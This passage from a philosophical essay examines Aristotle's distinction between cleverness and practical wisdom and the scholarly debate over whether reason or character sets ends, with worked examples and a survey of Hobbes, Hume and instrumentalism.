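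The Greek word for cleverness, *deinotes*, was unflattering. The article quotes an old speech in which the speaker asks his hearers to credit any point he makes well to truthfulness rather than *deinotes*. Aristotle uses the word for the same ability, but without the insult.

Scholars disagree about how much cleverness includes. In the manuscripts, the clever person can take the steps that lead to the mark and "hit upon them". The editor Ingram Bywater changed one word so that the person hits the mark instead. Greenwood (1909), in *Aristotle Nicomachean Ethics Book Six*, keeps the manuscripts' word and takes the phrase to mean discovering the steps. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* also keeps the word but takes the phrase to mean succeeding in the steps, and so confines cleverness to carrying out what one has already decided. That seems too narrow, because Aristotle soon afterwards places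 cleverness in the part of the soul that forms opinions, and because anyone who carries out a complicated plan has to keep working out what to do next.

"Unscrupulous" in English usually describes someone's methods. In this passage Aristotle applies the term *panourgia* based on the goal, so it would cover a man who ruins an innocent rival by entirely lawful means. Aristotle doesn't say here what to call someone who pursues a noble goal by framing an innocent man.

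### A disputed sentence

The next sentence has troubled editors because, in the manuscripts, Aristotle concludes that this is why we call the practically wise "clever" and "unscrupulous", though he has just defined unscrupulousness by its bad goal. Ross softens this to say that we call even men of practical wisdom "clever or smart", while *Reason in Action in Aristotle* keeps the harsher sense and has people call the wise "knaves". Aristotle might be reporting loose talk, since people do sometimes call a wise man sly when he gets his way. The German scholar Rassow defended the manuscripts by showing that the Greek for "wise" can be slightly rude and the Greek for "unscrupulous" slightly admiring. Greenwood answers that this is irrelevant, because Aristotle presents the sentence as a consequence of the distinction he has just drawn.

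Three other editors, Klein, Ramsauer and Susemihl, add a second "the" to the Greek, so that Aristotle says we call both the wise and the unscrupulous clever. *Of the uses of wisdom and prudence* and *What is the use of philosophical wisdom and prudence?* both translate the sentence this way. Greenwood thinks the extra "the" is hard to justify. He would swap two words instead, so that Aristotle says we call clever people either wise or unscrupulous. Both changes fit the argument better than the manuscripts do, and the choice between them matters little because the definition already allows both kinds of people to be clever.

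Aristotle reports a looser use of the term earlier in Book 6, where he remarks that people credit some animals with practical wisdom because they show foresight about their own lives. His point there is that practical wisdom differs between species, since what is good for humans is not what is good for fish, whereas white is white for everyone. Taken strictly, the remark would contradict his later argument that practical wisdom requires good character, since a squirrel can store nuts without having a good character. Aristotle also denies that animals have any share in action, in his sense of the word. His remark probably means only that an animal with foresight resembles a wise person in looking ahead.

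### Getting what you want without deliberating well

A few chapters before defining cleverness, Aristotle considers a bad or weak-willed man who calculates correctly and gets what he set out to get. In one sense the man has deliberated correctly, but what he has got is "a great evil". Aristotle thinks that having deliberated well is a good thing, so he reserves "good deliberation" (*euboulia*) for correctness that attains something good. Ross calls the bad man "clever" in his translation of this passage. Greenwood's Greek text doesn't contain the word here, but the man fits the later definition.

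In the opposite case, someone reaches a good result by a false step. Suppose a man wants to give a sick guest a wholesome meal. He reasons that fish is wholesome and that the dish in front of him is fish. In fact it is chicken, which is wholesome too. The guest eats well, but Aristotle doesn't count this as good deliberation either, because the link in the host's reasoning, that the dish is fish, was false. Nor does he count deliberation that reaches the right answer too slowly. Good deliberation has to be right about the end, the way of reaching it and the time.

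Aristotle allows that people can deliberate well about some particular end as well as about living well in general. He is more likely to be thinking of someone with good judgment in one limited part of life than of a man who deliberates well about burglary. He has just said that good deliberation attains what is good, and he again requires a good end when he speaks of practical wisdom "in some particular respect".

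Aristotle uses the test of deliberate mistakes to separate practical wisdom from craft. The test also separates practical wisdom from cleverness, although he doesn't apply it there himself. A lawyer who takes a bribe and loses a case on purpose, skilfully enough that his client thinks he tried to win, is as clever as ever, but nobody would say that betraying his client showed practical wisdom.

### The eye of the soul

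To explain why a bad person can't have practical wisdom, Aristotle compares an intellectual power to an eye, as Plato did when he described sharp-sighted rogues. Aristotle says this "eye of the soul" doesn't reach its developed state without virtue. *Of the uses of wisdom and prudence* takes the eye to be cleverness itself.

Aristotle argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise of the form "since the end, or what is best, is such and such", and the argument doesn't depend on what that end is. But what is best is evident only to a good person, because wickedness distorts our view and deceives us about where to start. Aristotle leaves one step unstated, that a person who starts from a false view of what is best isn't wise, however well he reasons from it.

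Aristotle gives some support for the idea of distortion earlier in Book 6, where he connects *sophrosyne* (temperance) with words meaning "preserving practical wisdom". Pleasure and pain, he says, corrupt judgements about what to do, but not judgements such as that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. A greedy man can add up a column of figures as well as anyone, but his greed may affect his view of what the money is for.

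### Natural virtue and full virtue

Aristotle says that cleverness is related to practical wisdom as natural virtue is to full virtue, in that the two are similar but not the same. By natural virtue he means the bravery, justice or self-control that people, including children, and animals seem to have to some extent from birth. Without understanding, these traits do harm. Aristotle compares them to a strong body that moves without sight and falls more heavily because of its strength. For example, a fearless boy will dive off a harbour wall without checking the depth of the water, which a timid boy would not do.

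Aristotle says that when someone with a natural virtue acquires understanding, his state becomes full virtue "while still like what it was". Greenwood takes this to mean that the trait itself doesn't change, any more than a blind man's muscles change when he recovers his sight. It gets a new name because it now belongs to a better whole. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* gives understanding a larger role, arguing that a natural leaning towards generosity has to become an aim specific enough to act on, such as helping this person, now, in this way. A generous boy who learns to ask whether his money will reach the person who needs it does seem to want something slightly different from before, and Greenwood's comparison leaves out that change.

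So full virtue requires practical wisdom. Aristotle thinks Socrates was wrong to say that the virtues are forms of wisdom, but right that they can't exist without it. As evidence, he notes that everyone defines a virtue as a state "in accordance with the right rule", and the right rule is the one that practical wisdom gives. He adds that the rule must also be present in the person who acts. This deals with the patient who obeys his doctor, because a man who always takes good advice acts in accordance with the right rule without having it himself.

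*Reason in Action in Aristotle* points out that Aristotle could have answered the complaint that practical wisdom is useless by arguing only that acting well requires virtue and virtue requires practical wisdom. The article asks why he also argues that practical wisdom requires virtue, and suggests that he wants to show that practical wisdom is exercised in carrying out decisions as well as in making them. It gives the example of a woman who decides to offer money to her proud, unemployed brother. She still has to work out whether to raise the subject at his house or over lunch, and what to say when he refuses. Surgeons have to improvise too, so improvising doesn't by itself set practical wisdom apart. But the surgeon's motives don't affect whether the patient recovers, whereas the sister acts generously only if her brother's need guides what she does at each step.

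If practical wisdom and full virtue each require the other, it is hard to see how anyone could acquire either. The problem is less serious if they develop together from things people can have separately, such as natural traits, good habits, cleverness and experience. Aristotle doesn't describe this development in these chapters, but some of his remarks fit it. He says that young people can be excellent mathematicians, but nobody thinks they can have practical wisdom, because it requires experience of particular cases, which takes time. He also recommends listening to older and experienced people even when they can't prove what they say, since experience "has given them an eye". A young person can therefore begin by obeying someone else and gradually come to see the point for himself.

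More surprisingly, Aristotle concludes that anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues. He accepts that a person may acquire one natural virtue before another, because nature doesn't equip him equally well for each, but he denies that this is true of full virtues. On this view, a soldier who stands firm in battle but cheats at cards has natural courage at most. Greenwood infers that a person whose character has developed unevenly hasn't yet acquired any true virtue, which must mean that very few people have any. It isn't obvious why one should go so far, since a miser's stinginess could easily spoil his judgement about presents but leave his judgement about danger intact.

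### Four people raise money for a city

Suppose a city's aqueduct is failing and the official in charge has to raise 100,000 drachmas before summer. A levy on the large estates could bring in 70,000 and a harbour toll 30,000. Four people, Helen, Victor, Simon and Martha, each face this task in cities that are otherwise alike.

Helen wants everyone to have water and the cost to be shared fairly. She realises that the landowners can't pay until after the harvest, so she borrows against the levy, and she keeps the toll low enough for ships to keep coming. When she visits the most stubborn landowner, she notices that he minds his neighbour getting off lightly more than he minds paying, so she shows him the neighbour's bill. The money arrives in time. Helen is good, clever and practically wise. She might still have failed through bad luck, for example if a storm had sunk half the merchant fleet,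 without being any less wise.

Victor wants to rule the city. He chooses the same levy and toll, breaks no laws and raises the money two weeks early. The grateful citizens put him in charge of the treasury, as he had planned. He is as clever as Helen, but he lacks virtue and therefore practical wisdom. Aristotle would call him unscrupulous despite his lawful methods, and would say that he had calculated correctly but gained a great evil.

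Simon arrives at the same plan as Helen, for the same reasons, and decides to call on the landowners. But he enjoys their hospitality and keeps staying for another dinner, each time intending to mention the levy the next morning. By summer he has 40,000 drachmas and feels guilty. He is weak-willed, meaning he acts against his own judgement of what is best. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* reports that, in Book 7, Aristotle says a weak-willed person can be clever but cannot be practically wise.

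This is a problem if cleverness is the ability to carry out decisions, because Simon hasn't carried his out. The article offers two explanations. Simon may be very good at carrying out his decisions while he sticks to them, but give them up too easily. Or he may be using his cleverness to satisfy his appetite, since he has been ingenious in collecting invitations. Either way, he has a true view of what is best and the skill to act on it, but he lacks the steadiness of good character.

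Martha wants what Helen wants, and a dinner wouldn't distract her from it. She rightly believes that those who have more should pay more, but she assumes that the owners of the grandest houses have the most money, when several of them are deep in debt. She also sets the toll so high that ships start using the next port. She raises 25,000. Aristotle says that a man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, won't make anybody healthy, and that a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. Martha likewise knows the general principle but not the particular facts she needs to apply it. She has natural virtue, like the strong body that moves without sight, but she isn't clever, so she can't be practically wise. Without practical wisdom, she isn't fully virtuous either.

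Martha had expected the merchants to pay her toll out of gratitude to the city. Suppose instead that the next port silts up, so the ships have to come back and pay, and she collects the whole 100,000 after all. Aristotle would still deny that she had deliberated well, because she reached a good end by a false step in her reasoning.

Daniel, the adviser who never asks what a plan is for, doesn't quite match any of the four. Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to hit the mark "we have set before ourselves", and Victor sets his own mark, while Daniel gets his from his clients. Daniel has Victor's skill but not his ambition, and Aristotle doesn't discuss anyone like him here.

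### What does a bad person fail to see?

Victor is the hardest case for the claim that vice blinds people. He can predict what Helen would do in almost any situation. He makes moving speeches about what the city owes its poorest districts, and they work because he knows exactly what his listeners think is good. He also knows all the facts about estates and harbours.

Aristotle describes the failure more exactly when he discusses temperance. A person ruined by pleasure or pain doesn't see that he ought to choose and do everything "for the sake of" the right end. So Victor can know that decent people want the poor to have water without treating this as a reason for anything he does himself. Similarly, Aristotle says that boys who study philosophy or physics have no conviction about the first principles and "merely use the proper language". That description also suits Victor's speeches.

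*Reason in Action in Aristotle* sharpens the point with a distinction from the philosopher Sarah Broadie. A guiding end is specific enough to direct action, such as repairing the aqueduct. A defining end is the more general aim behind it, such as treating the citizens fairly or becoming popular. Helen and Victor have the same guiding end but different defining ends. For months nobody can tell them apart, until the repairs reach a district of foreigners who have no vote and whom nobody else cares about. Helen carries on, but Victor stops, and he is right to stop given what he wants. Until then he was clever and had a good goal, in the sense that he really was trying to repair the aqueduct. He still lacked practical wisdom, because he didn't see what made the goal worth pursuing.

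A sceptic might object that Victor hasn't failed to see anything, because he knows that the foreigners are thirsty and doesn't care. Perhaps he and Helen see the same things and differ only in what they want, in which case the eye of the soul is only a figure of speech.

Aristotle can point out that wants affect judgement. An official who takes a share of a toll, for example, will find it easy to believe that the toll hurts nobody. But this shows only that vice often deceives people, and a villain who was honest with himself could escape this deception. It therefore doesn't establish Aristotle's conclusion that no bad person can be practically wise.

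Aristotle could also say that Victor is mistaken about his own good. Victor thinks that power will make his life go well, and if it won't, he has a false belief about something that matters even to him. But Aristotle would then have to show that justice is good for the just person. Greenwood notices that Aristotle first describes practical wisdom as concerned with what is good and advantageous for oneself. He adds what is just and noble only when he raises the complaint that practical wisdom is useless, and he writes as if the two were the same. Greenwood says that this ought to be proved and that Aristotle "appears to shirk this proof". Aristotle's account of happiness as activity in accordance with virtue might supply the proof, but anyone who sympathises with Victor will doubt that account too.

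According to *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, Aristotle holds that even a weak-willed person keeps the right starting point. This raises a difficulty, because if Simon can see what is best and not do it, perhaps Victor can see what is best and not care about it. The most promising answer is that Simon does care, since he is ashamed of himself and would have been glad to come home with the money. If Victor feels nothing like this, it is hard to say how his seeing what is best would differ from knowing what other people would say. But this answer makes seeing what is best partly a matter of caring about it, and scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thought reason or character was responsible for seeing it.

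## Does practical wisdom choose ends, or only the means to them?

Helen wants the citizens to have water and Victor wants to rule them, and both raise the money by the same plan. If people get their ends from character and use thought only to work out how to reach them, Helen and Victor may think equally well and differ only in what they want. Practical wisdom would then be little more than cleverness plus good desires. If thought also helps people choose their ends, Victor may have reasoned badly about his.

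### Deliberation and the doctor

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. They assume the end and consider how to reach it.

When Aristotle says that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, he probably means that healing isn't in question while she is working out how to heal. A doctor may still wonder whether to operate on a dying man or give up medicine for farming. If she asks whether to operate at all, she has started a new deliberation, perhaps with the patient's comfort as its end. Sapkota (2016), in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action*, suggests that people can settle on an end by deliberating, but that it works as an end only once they stop deliberating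 about it. On this reading, people can reason about almost any of their ends. Happiness is the exception because nobody wants it for the sake of anything else, so there is no higher end on which to base a decision about whether to pursue it.

Two sentences in Book 6 are harder to explain in this way. Aristotle says that virtue gives people the right mark to aim at, and practical wisdom leads them to the right means. At the end of the book, he says again that virtue determines the end and practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it. Ross's "means" is narrower than the Greek phrase, which is literally "the things toward the end". Much of the modern dispute is about how much that phrase covers.

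Aristotle is blunter in the *Eudemian Ethics*. Bermúdez, in *Can reason establish the goals of action*, quotes a passage where Aristotle asks whether virtue makes the goal right or the steps toward it. He answers that it is the goal, because no reasoning establishes it and people have to presuppose it, as a theoretical science presupposes its starting points. So if either virtue or reason makes the goal right, it must be virtue. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle also remarks that virtue, natural or habituated, teaches the right belief about the starting point, and that reason does not.

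### What does practical wisdom grasp?

Elsewhere Aristotle writes as if wise people do think about ends. He says that someone who is, without qualification, good at deliberating can use calculation to aim at the best thing for human beings that action can achieve. Bermúdez answers that aiming well at a target is different from choosing it. An archer can be excellent without having any say in where the target stands.

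A sentence in chapter 9 of Book 6 looks more decisive, but it can be read in two ways. In Ross's translation, excellence in deliberation is correctness about "what conduces to the end of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension". The Greek for "of which" can refer either to the end or to what conduces to it. Similarly, in "the road to the village that the guidebook recommends", the guidebook may recommend the village or only the road. On the first reading, practical wisdom truly apprehends the end, so thought isn't confined to means. On the second, it apprehends what leads to the end, as the sentences about virtue and the mark would lead one to expect.

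Scholars on the same side of the debate read this clause differently. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, uses it as evidence that Aristotle thought discovering and specifying the end was partly an intellectual problem, and one for practical wisdom. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, also thinks that reason discerns good ends, but he takes the clause to be about means so that it agrees with the later sentences in Book 6. Jessica Moss, the leading defender of the view that character sets our ends, could accept that practical wisdom apprehends the end. According to Bermúdez, she takes the word for "apprehension" to mean recognising that one is working towards a given end, as a ship's pilot has to know which port he is making for, though the owner chose it. The clause is therefore weak evidence for either side.

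The better evidence that thought helps set our goals is more general. In Book 1 Aristotle says that the desiring part of the soul should listen to reason as a child listens to its father. As Bermúdez points out, if character set every goal and reason only carried them out, the father would be taking orders from the child. It is also hard to see how studying ethics could make people better, as Aristotle intends, if thinking never affected anyone's goals.

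### How habit could supply an end

Hämäläinen traces the view that reason discerns good ends back to Aspasius, who wrote the earliest surviving commentary on the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the second century AD. In the nineteenth century, the German scholars Julius Walter and Eduard Zeller argued that character does this instead, but few followed them until Moss revived the idea in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and a book published the next year.

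Moss has to explain how people could come to have good ends without reasoning their way to them. Her answer relies on *phantasia*, often translated as "imagination", the capacity by which things appear to us even when we aren't perceiving them. Suppose a boy shares his food with guests at first because his parents make him, but after a while he enjoys it. Having enjoyed it many times, he has a general picture of sharing as something good. He can then put the picture into words and deliberate about how to share, asking who is hungry and what is in the larder. His intellect supplies the words and the plan, but his end comes from what he has learnt to enjoy.

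The boy wants to share because sharing appears good to him, and that appearance can be true or false, so this account doesn't reduce reason to finding ways to satisfy blind desire. For Moss, the intellect has to find efficient means and also work out what would be generous or just in a particular situation, since that too counts as something "toward the end".

The main advantage of Moss's interpretation is that it takes what Aristotle says about virtue and the goal literally. It also explains why he cares so much about upbringing. He thinks most people follow their passions rather than arguments, and Bermúdez finds no case in Aristotle's works of a vicious person who reasons his way to better goals.

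Sapkota objects that defenders of this view take the sentence about virtue and the mark out of context. Aristotle is answering the complaint that practical wisdom would be useless to someone who was already good. He supposes for the sake of argument that a person has virtue and so the right goal, and says that this person would still need practical wisdom to take the right means. He then denies that anyone can be good in the strict sense without practical wisdom, so he may not think that virtue ever provides the right goal on its own. This objection accounts for the first sentence better than the second, which comes after the denial, when Aristotle is no longer supposing anything for the sake of argument. Sapkota notes that the Greek of the second sentence is awkward and might mean only that virtue *is* the end, but that would be a strange thing to say while explaining why good choice needs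 both virtue and practical wisdom.

A more promising reply is that by then "virtue" means full virtue, which already includes practical wisdom. On this reading, when Aristotle says that virtue determines the end, the virtue he means is partly a state of reason. The remark in Book 7 counts against this, because Aristotle says there that even natural virtue, which children have, can teach the right starting point.

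Simon, who meant to collect the levy but kept staying for dinner, raises a different problem. He is weak-willed, and a weak-willed person keeps the right starting point. If the starting point is the goal, Simon has the right goal without virtue, so virtue can't be necessary for it. Moss could reply that Simon's upbringing gave him a general goal, such as treating his fellow citizens fairly, but that he doesn't fully grasp what it requires of him tonight. Sapkota answers that, in that case, habit may give everyone only the general goal. A person brought up as a vegetarian might keenly collect animal skins because he has never noticed that his reason for not eating animals applies to skins too. A moment's thought might show him this, though more practice at refusing meat won't.

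Hämäläinen raises a related problem about choosing between goals. Moss compares recognising a good end to recognising a rose, which people can do by its look and smell without applying the concept of a rose each time. But nearly everyone can recognise a rose, and Aristotle says that finding the right thing to do is neither easy nor for everyone. In *On the Soul*, he also says that deciding whether to do this or that is a task for reasoning, because one has to measure the options by a single standard. Moss takes this to describe how reasoning creatures use appearances they already have. That may be right, but someone who must choose between visiting her father and finishing a friend's tax return has an attractive picture of each in mind, and it isn't clear how she could learn from a third picture which matters more.

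### Reasoning about what happiness is

Terence Irwin and John McDowell think Aristotle gave reason a larger part in setting ends, and Sapkota lists Richard Sorabji on the same side. Irwin argues that when we deliberate about what promotes happiness, we discover what it consists of and so form a more precise idea of it. Suppose a woman wonders whether holding public office belongs in a good life. She is asking what kind of life would be happy, not whether office would cause happiness as wine causes cheerfulness. If she thinks well, she may finish with a truer view of her end than she had at the start.

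It would be strange if Aristotle had no room for such thinking, since he spends much of his first book asking what happiness is. But Irwin and McDowell's interpretation requires them to find fault with what Aristotle says. Irwin concludes that Aristotle was wrong to say that there is no reasoning about ethical first principles, and McDowell thinks that Aristotle risks obscuring his own view. A misstatement is less likely given that Aristotle says in two treatises that reason doesn't supply the goal, and argues for that claim in one of them.

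One could instead say that people grasp ends by thought but not by reasoning, which is consistent with the denial that anyone reasons to a starting point. Aristotle calls such a grasp *nous*, or intuitive reason, and Hämäläinen thinks this is how reason discerns good ends. John Cooper similarly held that a virtuous person knows the ultimate end intuitively and can defend it afterwards by arguing from common opinions. Bermúdez objects that such arguments persuade only people whose upbringing has already given them a sense of what is good, so the grasp they start from isn't intellectual.

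Aristotle's remarks on intuitive reason don't settle the question. In Book 6 he writes that particular facts are the starting points for apprehending the end, that we must perceive them, and that "this perception is intuitive reason". A girl might see that one joke hurt her brother and another cheered him up, and from many such cases come to understand kindness. Hämäläinen can point out that Aristotle names a power of reason here, but Moss can respond that he calls it perception, and that on Moss's account a girl with good habits would learn this way.

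### Being a good friend to someone who is ill

Wiggins offers a way to give thought a role in settling ends without accusing Aristotle of a mistake. He points out that something can be "toward an end" in two ways. It can cause the end, as a drug relieves pain, in which case one can describe the end without mentioning the means. It can also be part of the end, as playing the slow movement is part of playing a sonata. If Aristotle's phrase includes the parts of an end, people who deliberate only about things toward the end can still deliberate about what it consists of.

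Suppose Ruth wants to be a good friend to her oldest friend, Tom, who is seriously ill in hospital. Aristotle's doctor can work backwards from health to a step to take this morning, but Ruth has nothing definite to work backwards from. A bus timetable can't help her until she knows that she ought to visit. She could go every day, look after his dog, read up on his treatment, tell him that she is frightened, or leave him in peace, but she can't do all of these. Each might be what being a good friend amounts to this month, rather than something that causes her to be one in the way that a drug causes relief.

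Ruth thinks about Tom. He hates people seeing him weak, which is a reason not to visit every day. But he was hurt when his father died and everybody tactfully kept away. His sister is already dealing with the doctors. He and Ruth have always argued about films, and nobody has argued with him about anything since he fell ill. She decides that being a good friend to him now means continuing to argue with him, and leaving when he gets tired. In deciding this, she specifies an end: she works out what would count as achieving something she had only vaguely in mind. Now she can look for the means. She finds out when the ward allows visitors, asks a colleague to take her Thursday shift, and chooses a film that he can watch in bed.

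Ruth could have failed even if she had got everything after the specification right. If she had decided that a good friend keeps an ill man cheerful, she might have organised a rota of jolly visitors that ran perfectly while Tom dreaded every one of them. An instrumentalist could fairly say that this would only be a mistake about causes, because she wanted Tom to feel better and chose something that made him feel worse. But suppose Tom asks her whether he is dying, and she knows that a lie would comfort him and he would never find out. She may still think that a good friend wouldn't tell it. She isn't disagreeing with anyone about the lie's effects, and knowing more about them wouldn't help her decide. The result also matters less than it does with a drug, which has failed if it doesn't relieve pain. Ruth is still being a good friend to Tom even if he dies the next day.

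If there are no causes to discover, though, Ruth may seem free to specify friendship however she likes. She could decide that a good friend sends a card, because cards are quick. The dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* uses Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to address this worry about arbitrary specification, and notes that a person's other ends bear on how she should specify any one of them. Ruth has children, so she shouldn't conclude that friendship means sleeping at the hospital. Her other ends rule out some answers, but they might fit the card as well as the visit. To prefer the visit, she has to see that Tom needs company more than a card. Russell (2014) describes practical wisdom as a family of skills for finding what would be beneficial here and now, and says a person needs these skills to make an indeterminate end more determinate in a way that really does good.

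Bermúdez, following A. W. Price, objects that the ends Aristotle mentions aren't usually so vague. Aristotle's examples include healing, being fit, wealth and pleasure. He also compares ends to the starting points of a science, and nobody could prove theorems from an axiom that was still indefinite. This is a good reason to doubt that all deliberation begins as Ruth's does. A doctor with a feverish patient, for example, generally knows what recovery would be. But happiness, on Aristotle's own account, is as vague as friendship.

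Moss objects that specifying an end "merely makes explicit what is already contained in the appearance". Ruth's upbringing made her care about her friends, and her intellect worked out what that required on a hospital ward. Moss can therefore accept nearly everything in the story. She and Wiggins disagree about whether Ruth's conclusion was already there in what she wanted. If Ruth thinks, "Of course, that's what I meant all along", Moss's description fits well. But Ruth might realise that she has been too careful with all her friends, and start being franker with the healthy ones. In that case, thinking about Tom seems to have changed her idea of friendship, and so to have contributed to the end itself.

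### Does Victor think badly?

Victor can specify ends too. He wants to rule the city, which might mean holding the highest office or being the man every office-holder has to ask for money. After careful thought, he settles on the treasury. Even Daniel, who never questions a client's aim, sometimes has to specify it. The baker wants his sister "out" of the business, and Daniel must find out whether she could keep a small share without a vote. So clever people can make a vague end definite, whether the end is good or bad. If practical wisdom involves more thought than cleverness, the extra thought must be about what living well consists of, and it must reach the right answer.

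On Moss's interpretation, Victor may reason without error, like a geometer who has learnt a false axiom but makes no mistakes in his proofs. He falsely believes that power is the best thing in life because it appears to him better than it is, so he does have a defect of cognition. But the defect began in the part of his soul that habit trains, and better reasoning wouldn't have prevented it. Helen is wiser because she starts from the truth, though Victor may reason just as well as she does.

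Irwin and McDowell can find a fault in Victor's thinking itself, since he has either reached a poor view of what living well consists of or never seriously considered the question. But then it is puzzling that nobody can argue him out of his view. Aristotle would say that arguments can't persuade Victor because he never learnt to enjoy acting fairly. That is plausible, but it means that part of the fault lies in his character after all. If the fault is instead in his intuitive reason, the failure of argument is less puzzling, since one wouldn't expect to argue a person into seeing something.

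For Wiggins, too, a bad person's choices show that he misconceives the end. Wiggins takes Aristotle to hold that we wish for the good because we think it good, and don't merely think it good because we wish for it. If so, Victor's wish for power depends on an opinion that can be mistaken. Holding that opinion is an intellectual defect only if there is a truth about what is good for him that doesn't depend on what he wants, which an instrumentalist would deny.

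Bermúdez proposes a compromise in which reason sets ends indirectly, by shaping character. A stingy man who wishes he were more generous can make himself buy the first round every Friday until he begins to like it. He uses reason to choose the practice that leads him to value generosity. Victor might have done something similar when he was younger, and his failure to do so could be a failure of thought. But the stingy man already wished to be generous, and Bermúdez accepts that people can reshape themselves in this way only if others have brought them up well enough to want to. If Victor's parents taught him to admire only winning, the failure of thought may have been theirs.

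*Why does Aristotle Think that Ethical Virtue is Required for Practical Wisdom?* considers people who act well but have to fight their appetites to do it. They have the right view and act on it, so it is unclear why Aristotle denies them practical wisdom. The article argues that their reason is still deficient, because they don't take a specifically rational kind of pleasure in fine action. Victor would have this failing to a much greater degree, since he enjoys watching his plan work but takes no pleasure in foreigners having water. Whether that makes him worse at thinking depends on whether enjoying a fine action is part of understanding it. It may be, since it is hard to imagine someone who understood a joke perfectly but had never found any joke funny.

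## Could reasoning about means be the whole of practical reason?

Aristotle's readers disagree about whether Victor's thinking or his upbringing is to blame for his wanting power above everything else, but they all assume that he has gone wrong somewhere. An instrumentalist sees no mistake in that desire and thinks Victor reasons well as long as he finds the best way to rule the city without giving up anything he wants more, even if he is a bad man. Callicles came close to this view in Plato's *Gorgias* before he retreated. People usually credit it to Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, though neither held quite the version that instrumentalists defend today.

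### Hobbes, Hume and Bertrand Russell

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes compares thoughts to "scouts and spies" that find the way to whatever a person desires. He infers that a man who doesn't much want power, riches, knowledge or honour can't have much judgement, because nothing keeps his thoughts moving. Prudence, for Hobbes, is noticing how things serve one's aim when most people would miss it. It comes from experience, so a plain farmer is more prudent about his own household than a royal adviser is about another man's. Prudence that uses unjust or dishonest means is "that crooked wisdom which is called craft".

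"Prudence" is also a common translation of Aristotle's *phronesis*, but what Hobbes describes is much closer to cleverness. Aristotle calls a clever man unscrupulous because of his goal, whereas Hobbes calls a prudent man crafty because of his methods. Victor broke no laws on his way to the treasury, so if he told no lies either, Hobbes would have to call him prudent rather than crafty.

Hobbes still thinks desires can go wrong. He counts passions much stronger than other people's as madness, and says that an excessive desire for revenge becomes rage when it turns into a habit. But he is judging the passion's strength and its effect on the person, not whether its object is worth having.

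Hume went further, arguing in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reasoning never moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. If we cared about neither a cause nor its effect, learning that one produces the other wouldn't affect what we did. Desire or aversion moves us to act, and reasoning directs the action. Since reason can't move us by itself, it can't oppose a passion either. Hume concludes that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions".

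Aristotle also said that intellect by itself moves nothing, but he thought that desires could be right or wrong. Hume has a further argument that reason, at least, can't condemn them. A belief is false if it doesn't match what it represents, but a passion represents nothing, so it can't be true or false. When I am angry, Hume says, my anger no more refers to anything else than my being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. He thinks that only what can be true or false can agree or conflict with reason. We may call a desire for some fruit unreasonable if it rests on a false belief that the fruit is delicious, but strictly speaking only the belief is unreasonable. If no false belief is involved, Hume thinks it isn't unreasonable even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

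The comparison with thirst is doubtful. If the baker were angry with his sister, he would be angry about something he thought she had done, such as taking money from the till. Hume can reply that this belief accompanies the anger, and that it is the belief that might be false. But the baker would also see what she did as a wrong against him. Hume would need to explain that part of anger without giving reason anything to correct.

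Hume has a good explanation, though, of why people think that reason opposes the passions. Some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that we hardly feel them, and we mistake them for reason because reasoning is calm too. Helen's concern for the foreigners without water might look like insight because it is also calm.

Two centuries later, in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), Bertrand Russell turned the view into a definition. He wrote that reason is choosing the right means to an end one wishes to achieve, and has nothing to do with choosing ends. A definition can't settle the dispute, because someone can accept it and still ask whether people think well or badly about their ends, even if that thinking isn't called reason. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) defines practical reason more broadly, as the capacity to settle by reflection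 what one is to do, which leaves open how much of the reflection concerns means.

Other writers treated the narrowing of reason as a fact about modern society. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished purposive rationality, in which people weigh ends, means and side effects, from value rationality, in which they do something because they think it right, whatever the consequences. Max Horkheimer, in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), complained that "subjective" reason, which people use to find means to purposes they take for granted, had displaced an older "objective" reason, which they could use to judge the purposes themselves. If he was right, people who find instrumentalism obvious may have absorbed it from the society around them, though it could still be true.

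### Can an end be irrational in itself?

The best reason to be an instrumentalist is that nobody has shown how a final end could be irrational in itself. Suppose Helen tries to talk Victor out of wanting power. She can tell him that rulers are lonely, but that is a claim about power's effects, and he may know it already. She can remind him that he wants his children to like him, but then she is appealing to something else he wants. If he has all the facts and has weighed everything he cares about, she can only say that power isn't worth it, and he will say that it is. They could settle a disagreement about the depth of a harbour by lowering a weighted rope, but it is hard to think of a comparable test for whether power is worth wanting.

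This serious challenge also applies to the instrumentalist's own rule. John Broome imagines a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume would have nothing to correct. *Instrumental Rationality* (Kolodny and Brunero, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) reports that many philosophers now read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason, including the instrumental kind.

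Hume's account also goes wrong in the opposite case. A driver who intends to get to Memphis and believes that the northbound motorway leads there is coherent when he stays on it, even if it leads somewhere else. He is misinformed, but unlike the singer on the windowsill, he has taken what he thinks are the means to his end.

An instrumentalist who wants to call the singer irrational therefore needs a rule that people must take the means to their ends, which someone can break without believing anything false. This raises the question of what makes it a rule of reason. If it is mysterious how an end could be irrational in itself, it may be just as mysterious how failing to pursue an end could be irrational.

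The rule also gives nobody a reason to act unless there is already a reason to pursue some end. It passes reasons from ends to means, so if there is reason to repair the aqueduct, there is reason to raise the money. Instrumentalists usually add that people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their desires, but that is already a claim, though an undemanding one, about which ends people have reason to pursue.

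### Korsgaard's argument

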